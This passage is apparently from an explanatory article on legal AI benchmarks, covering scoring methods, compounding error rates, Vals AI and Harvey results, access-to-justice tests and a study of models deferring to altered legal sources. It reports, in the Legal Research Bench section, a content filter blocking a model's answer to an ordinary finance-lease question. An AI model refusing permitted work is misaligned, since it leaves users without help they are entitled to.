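*ChJGBench* combines the two methods. The model being tested receives the court's findings of fact and writes the reasoning and the ruling. A second model then lists the key points of reasoning in the draft and in the real judgment, and labels how well each point in one list matches each point in the other. A program, rather than the second model, calculates the overall score from these labels, so elegant writing is less likely to affect it.

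For numbers, the program uses a stricter formula than LawBench. It divides the difference between the predicted and actual numbers by the larger one and subtracts the result from 1. Predicting 12 months when the court gave 36 scores 0.33, compared with 0.81 on LawBench. The program uses the same formula for fines and for payments in civil cases.

The answer key is still a single court's judgment. If the court had first decided what kind of guarantee Wei's sister gave and then dismissed the claim against her, a draft that reasoned like Answer B would miss one of the points in the key. A list of acceptable alternatives would solve this, but lawyers would have to write one for every case.

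## What benchmark scores say about readiness for legal practice

Few law firms have time to test every AI product properly. In Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI says that firms suffer from "pilot fatigue" after testing one tool after another. Firms may therefore take a high published score as a sign that a model is ready for use, instead of testing it themselves.

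### From a high score to fitness for use

Suppose a firm that advises lenders reads that a model scored 88% on LegalBench and wants to use the model to check guarantees like the one Wei's sister signed. The score supports that plan only if the benchmark's tasks and inputs resemble the firm's. LegalBench mostly tests American contract clauses, while the sister's liability depends on a Chinese time limit. A LegalBench item is also usually a tidy paragraph, but the firm might give the model a photographed loan note and two years of phone messages.

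The firm must also be able to tolerate the model's worst likely mistake, which an average score doesn't show. A mislabelled clause may waste a minute of a reviewer's time, but if the model misses the six-month limit, a lender can lose its whole claim against the guarantor. The model's answer shouldn't change when another lawyer rewords the question. Finally, someone with the time, the knowledge and the original documents has to catch the remaining mistakes.

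In their January 2026 survey, Hu, Liu and colleagues divide the evaluation of legal models into result, process and constraint. Result covers whether the output is right, and process covers whether the reasoning is sound and cites real, relevant law. Constraint covers fairness, safety and reliability, including whether the model still performs well when someone changes the input to mislead it. A model can fail on constraint even if its results and reasoning look correct, for example by proposing longer sentences for rural defendants.

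Averaging the three would be misleading, because accurate citations don't make up for an unfair criminal sentence. Most legal benchmark scores measure results, though rubrics such as PLawBench's cover part of the process. Hu, Liu and colleagues find that tests of constraint still neglect privacy and abusive language.

### Ten steps at 95%

Even when the tasks match, small error rates add up over a long assignment, as they did over the four steps of IRAC. Suppose checking a guarantee takes ten steps, from reading the date on the note to calculating the deadline, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is

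0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So about four files in ten would contain a mistake. To get nine files in ten completely right, the model would need almost 99% accuracy on each step.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. An illegible scan can cause mistakes at several steps, which concentrates them in fewer files. With the same accuracy per step, 95% of files would be faultless if all the mistakes fell in the other 5%, but only 50% would be faultless if no file had more than one mistake. A firm therefore has to test whole files to find out which case is closer to what happens in practice.

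The reviewer matters as much as the model, so a model that is safe enough in one office could be too risky in another. A lawyer who catches four out of five mistakes reduces the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, which raises the share of error-free files from 60% to 90%. If the lawyer trusts the model and catches only one mistake in five, the share rises only to 66%.

### AI tools against lawyers on research questions

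There is good evidence, including direct comparisons with lawyers, that AI can do useful legal work. The legal research study in Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (VLAIR) compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law. Firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI.

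Lawyers and law librarians then marked all the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools on accuracy, at 80%, but the specialist tools averaged six points more for their sources. One question contained the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, and the lawyers and three of the four products identified the error and applied the right law.

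The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the lawyers. They wrote shorter answers, which sometimes left out points in the reference answer, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products. They also did better on four of the ten question types. Scores on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, although ChatGPT's didn't fall.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. According to Vals AI, the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, their average lead was 9 points. These margins would put the overall averages about 21 points apart, but the reported gap is between 5 and 9.

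Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the study may leave out tools that did badly. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The answers date from July 2025, so they are a poor guide to current products. The questions were already clearly formulated, usually with a note on which jurisdiction's law to search, while a client's first account of a problem seldom includes a clear legal question or the jurisdiction.

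AI also did well in a 2026 Stanford study, in which law professors who marked answers blind preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is impressive because professors know the subject well and are demanding readers. But comparing finished answers leaves out much of legal practice, such as drawing the facts out of a nervous client, searching a disorganised file and taking responsibility for the advice. A preference also shows only which answer is better, so the preferred answer could still miss a filing deadline and lose the case.

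### Research answers that must be complete

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests newer models and marks them more strictly. Models can search court decisions and the web for up to three hours per question. In one public sample question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt and won't honour its warranty. The haulier wants to know if it can stop paying the finance company.

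Under Virginia's rules on finance leases, the haulier can't stop paying once it has accepted the trailers, because the finance company only provided the money. To answer well, a model has to identify the type of lease, find the rule and explain who bears the loss. Anthropic's content filter blocked Claude Sonnet 5's answer to this ordinary question.

Practising lawyers wrote the questions and a rubric for each, averaging about nine items per rubric. An answer counts as correct only if it satisfies every item. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the 208 private test questions, at 55.77%. Three other models tied for second with one fewer correct answer.

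The best models fail almost half the time, but many of the failed answers lack only one or two required points, so a failed answer isn't necessarily useless. Vals AI defends the strict rule by arguing that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, since it may look sound while missing something critical. That is true for a reader who relies on the answer as it stands, but a lawyer who uses it to start her own research might still save hours. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, one of the models in second place, took about five minutes and cost 59 cents per question.

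Progress has also been fast. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview version from February 2026, scored only 20.67% on research. Yet it ranks fourth on Vals AI's LegalBench table with 87.40%, well ahead of many models that do far better on research. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.29% on research and Gemini 3 Flash 18.27%, although they are about a tenth of a point apart on LegalBench, which is close to saturation. A firm that chose between them by their LegalBench scores would have missed this difference almost entirely.

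Scores also vary by subject, averaging 48.8% across all models on health law and 15.9% on family law, although only 22 questions covered family law. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as court decisions that disagree. Reconciling them is a large part of an appeal court's work, so an overall score may overstate how much a model would help there.

GPT-5.4, a language model, does the marking, which adds some uncertainty. It agreed with the majority of three experts 87.4% of the time, while individual experts agreed with that majority 83.4% of the time on average. If each mark was pass or fail, the second figure means that the experts split two to one about half the time. The model compares well with a single expert, but the experts often disagreed about what counted as a complete answer.

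### Harvey's longer assignments

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. The tasks test agents, models that can open files, run programs and take many steps to complete a task. The instructions average only fifty words, like a note from a partner to a junior lawyer.

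One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. Some contracts let a customer or supplier cancel, or change the terms, if the company gets a new owner. The agent has to find these provisions in a data room that contains eight important contracts and other material that may not matter. It then writes a memo for the deal team and the board that rates each risk and recommends a response. The rubric has 57 criteria for nine problems planted in the files.

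The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price of the deal. This argument is persuasive for a missed risk but less so for other criteria, some of which concern formatting. It also depends on the report being sent out as written. But Harvey expects lawyers to review the work they delegate to agents, and a partner may be able to fix one omission in ten minutes.

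Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on 120 private LAB tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked first on 19 November, met 96.30% of the criteria but completed only 27.08% of the tasks. LAB has about 60 criteria per task. If the private tasks have a similar number and the model's misses were independent, it would meet every criterion in only about 10% of tasks (0.963⁶⁰). Its higher score suggests that the misses cluster in some tasks, leaving more tasks with none.

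The table gives the scores of five models on three benchmarks.

| Model | LegalBench (%) | Legal Research Bench (%) | LAB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30 | 54.81 | 27.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99 | 38.94 | 12.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21 | 46.15 | 12.92 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84 | 49.04 | 14.58 |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39 | 47.12 | 18.33 |

Gemini 4 Argon is the best of the five on all three, so the LegalBench scores aren't meaningless. But the other four rank in exactly the reverse order on LAB. LAB has only 120 tasks, so the gaps between neighbours in the LAB column could be due to chance. Even legal research scores can be a poor guide to LAB scores. Claude Opus 5.5 is eighth on Legal Research Bench with 50.48%, but 29th on LAB with 9.17%.

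Under strict marking, mistakes in the test itself can also badly distort scores. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet, which could have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Two language models grade the work, and Vals AI had to fix a bug that kept them from seeing tracked changes in Word files. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect memo with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time.

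Vals AI gives no pass rate for lawyers on LAB, and a junior lawyer might also miss one of 57 points in a first draft. The best model's score of 27% therefore doesn't show how far it is from a competent associate.

Harvey also has a commercial interest in what counts as good legal AI. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) puts the company's recent valuation at $11 billion. A benchmark on which general models fail most tasks could help Harvey sell a specialised product, and the tasks are likely to resemble the work Harvey's tools do. Outsiders can check for this bias because Harvey has published the code and many of the tasks, and because other companies have run the benchmark separately. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes another version with 120 private tasks, though Vals AI warns that the two sets of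 results aren't comparable.

### People who have no lawyer

LAB's users are lawyers at large firms, who can check an agent's work, whereas someone facing eviction usually can't. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, note that legal benchmark researchers often assume language models can widen access to justice, including for people who can't get a lawyer.

Vals AI and the funder NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for such people. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports the results. Legal aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios set in six US states, and the published evaluation used half of them. GPT-5 played the person with the problem. The models could search the web and ask questions. An automated grader marked each conversation against a rubric written by experts.

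The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing the person to a particular local service, such as a legal aid office or a court's self-help centre. Of the 23 models, 21 gave a national directory in at least 70% of their final responses. A directory isn't wrong, but a tenant still has to work out which listed office covers her county.

No model reached 80%, the minimum Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact. Qwen 3.8 Max had the best overall score, 76.37%. A threshold like this is a better guide to readiness than a ranking, though the choice of 80% is a matter of judgment. The simulated conversations may also have been easier than real ones, since GPT-5's descriptions of a problem are probably clearer than those of someone who has just received an eviction notice.

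But many of these people have no lawyer to compare the model with. According to a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests. For a tenant who would otherwise get no advice, a sound explanation of her rights may be an improvement, even if the model gives her a poor referral. But the model could also make her situation worse if it gets a deadline wrong and she stops looking for help.

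### When the source in front of the model is wrong

A tool that looks up the law can also return wrong or outdated information, such as an inaccurate summary or a repealed regulation. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when this happens in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. They use "sycophant" for a model that defers too readily to an official-looking source.

The 1,127 multiple-choice questions were built from pairs of European Union legal documents in which one affects the other, for instance by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The models answered first without the documents, then with the real ones, and then with altered versions. An alteration might change a rule's effective date, territory or exceptions, or which of two rules prevails, but it never stated the wrong answer outright. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text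 that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

Molfetta and colleagues ran similar tests with medical questions. Genuine sources reliably helped the models there, but in law the models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones and were too confident when the text was wrong. Larger models were more prone to this. The researchers suggest that models that follow instructions better can be worse at resisting false authority. Superficial changes to the questions' format also affected the answers.

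Deferring to the source isn't always a mistake, because the law may have changed since a model's training, and the model should generally trust the current text of a regulation over its memory. A skilfully altered copy might fool a lawyer too, and the study compares the results with medicine, not with lawyers. A language model also wrote the questions and the alterations. The tested models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024 and 2025.

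Legal Research Bench gives a more encouraging result for newer models that can search for themselves. On questions about whether a rule was still good law, or how it had changed, the average was 27.3%, close to the 28.4% for all questions. But nobody had tampered with the sources in that test. The two results are compatible if models can find the current version of a rule when they look for it, but often fail to question an outdated version they are given. That failure would be a risk for a firm whose internal database still contains old templates and memos.

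### What to test before use

Hu, Liu and colleagues recommend designing tests around the people who will use a model, because judges, lawyers and the public face different risks. Courts, for example, can use a model to sort new cases by complexity and recommend a procedure. A mistake can put a case in the wrong procedure and harm a party's rights before a judge has read the file. They therefore call for tests of how well a model responds to the facts and understands procedure. A court could run the model on closed files and change one detail at a time. The recommendation should change if the detail is legally relevant, such as the amount of the claim, and stay the same if it is irrelevant, such as the claimant's sex.

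Courts that use AI drafts also need to test how judges use them. Hu, Liu and colleagues warn that judges may follow a model's suggestions selectively and that it may be unclear who is accountable for the result. A trial could plant errors in some drafts and measure the share that judges correct, which is the figure missing from the calculation about ten steps.

The survey lists four problems for law firms: invented citations, law from the wrong jurisdiction, gaps in coverage and small errors in legal terms. Even research tools with a database have made some of these mistakes. Grupen and colleagues want LAB to help firms decide which parts of a job to delegate and where a lawyer's review matters most, but its tasks can't cover every firm's work. A firm could apply Vals AI's method to its own past questions by mixing its lawyers' answers with the tool's, removing the names and having two people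 mark each answer. It should record the worst mistake as well as the average mark, and also the time spent checking, because a tool isn't worth buying if checking its answers takes as long as the research it saves.

Tests of tools for the public should include vague and incomplete questions. The survey is concerned with whether a model works out what the person needs, asks for missing facts and admits when it has reached its limits. It describes the models of January 2026 as good enough for preliminary guidance but not for complex or high-stakes decisions. For a legal aid website, the results on local referrals suggest also calling the office that the model recommends to ask whether it serves the person's county and takes that kind of case.
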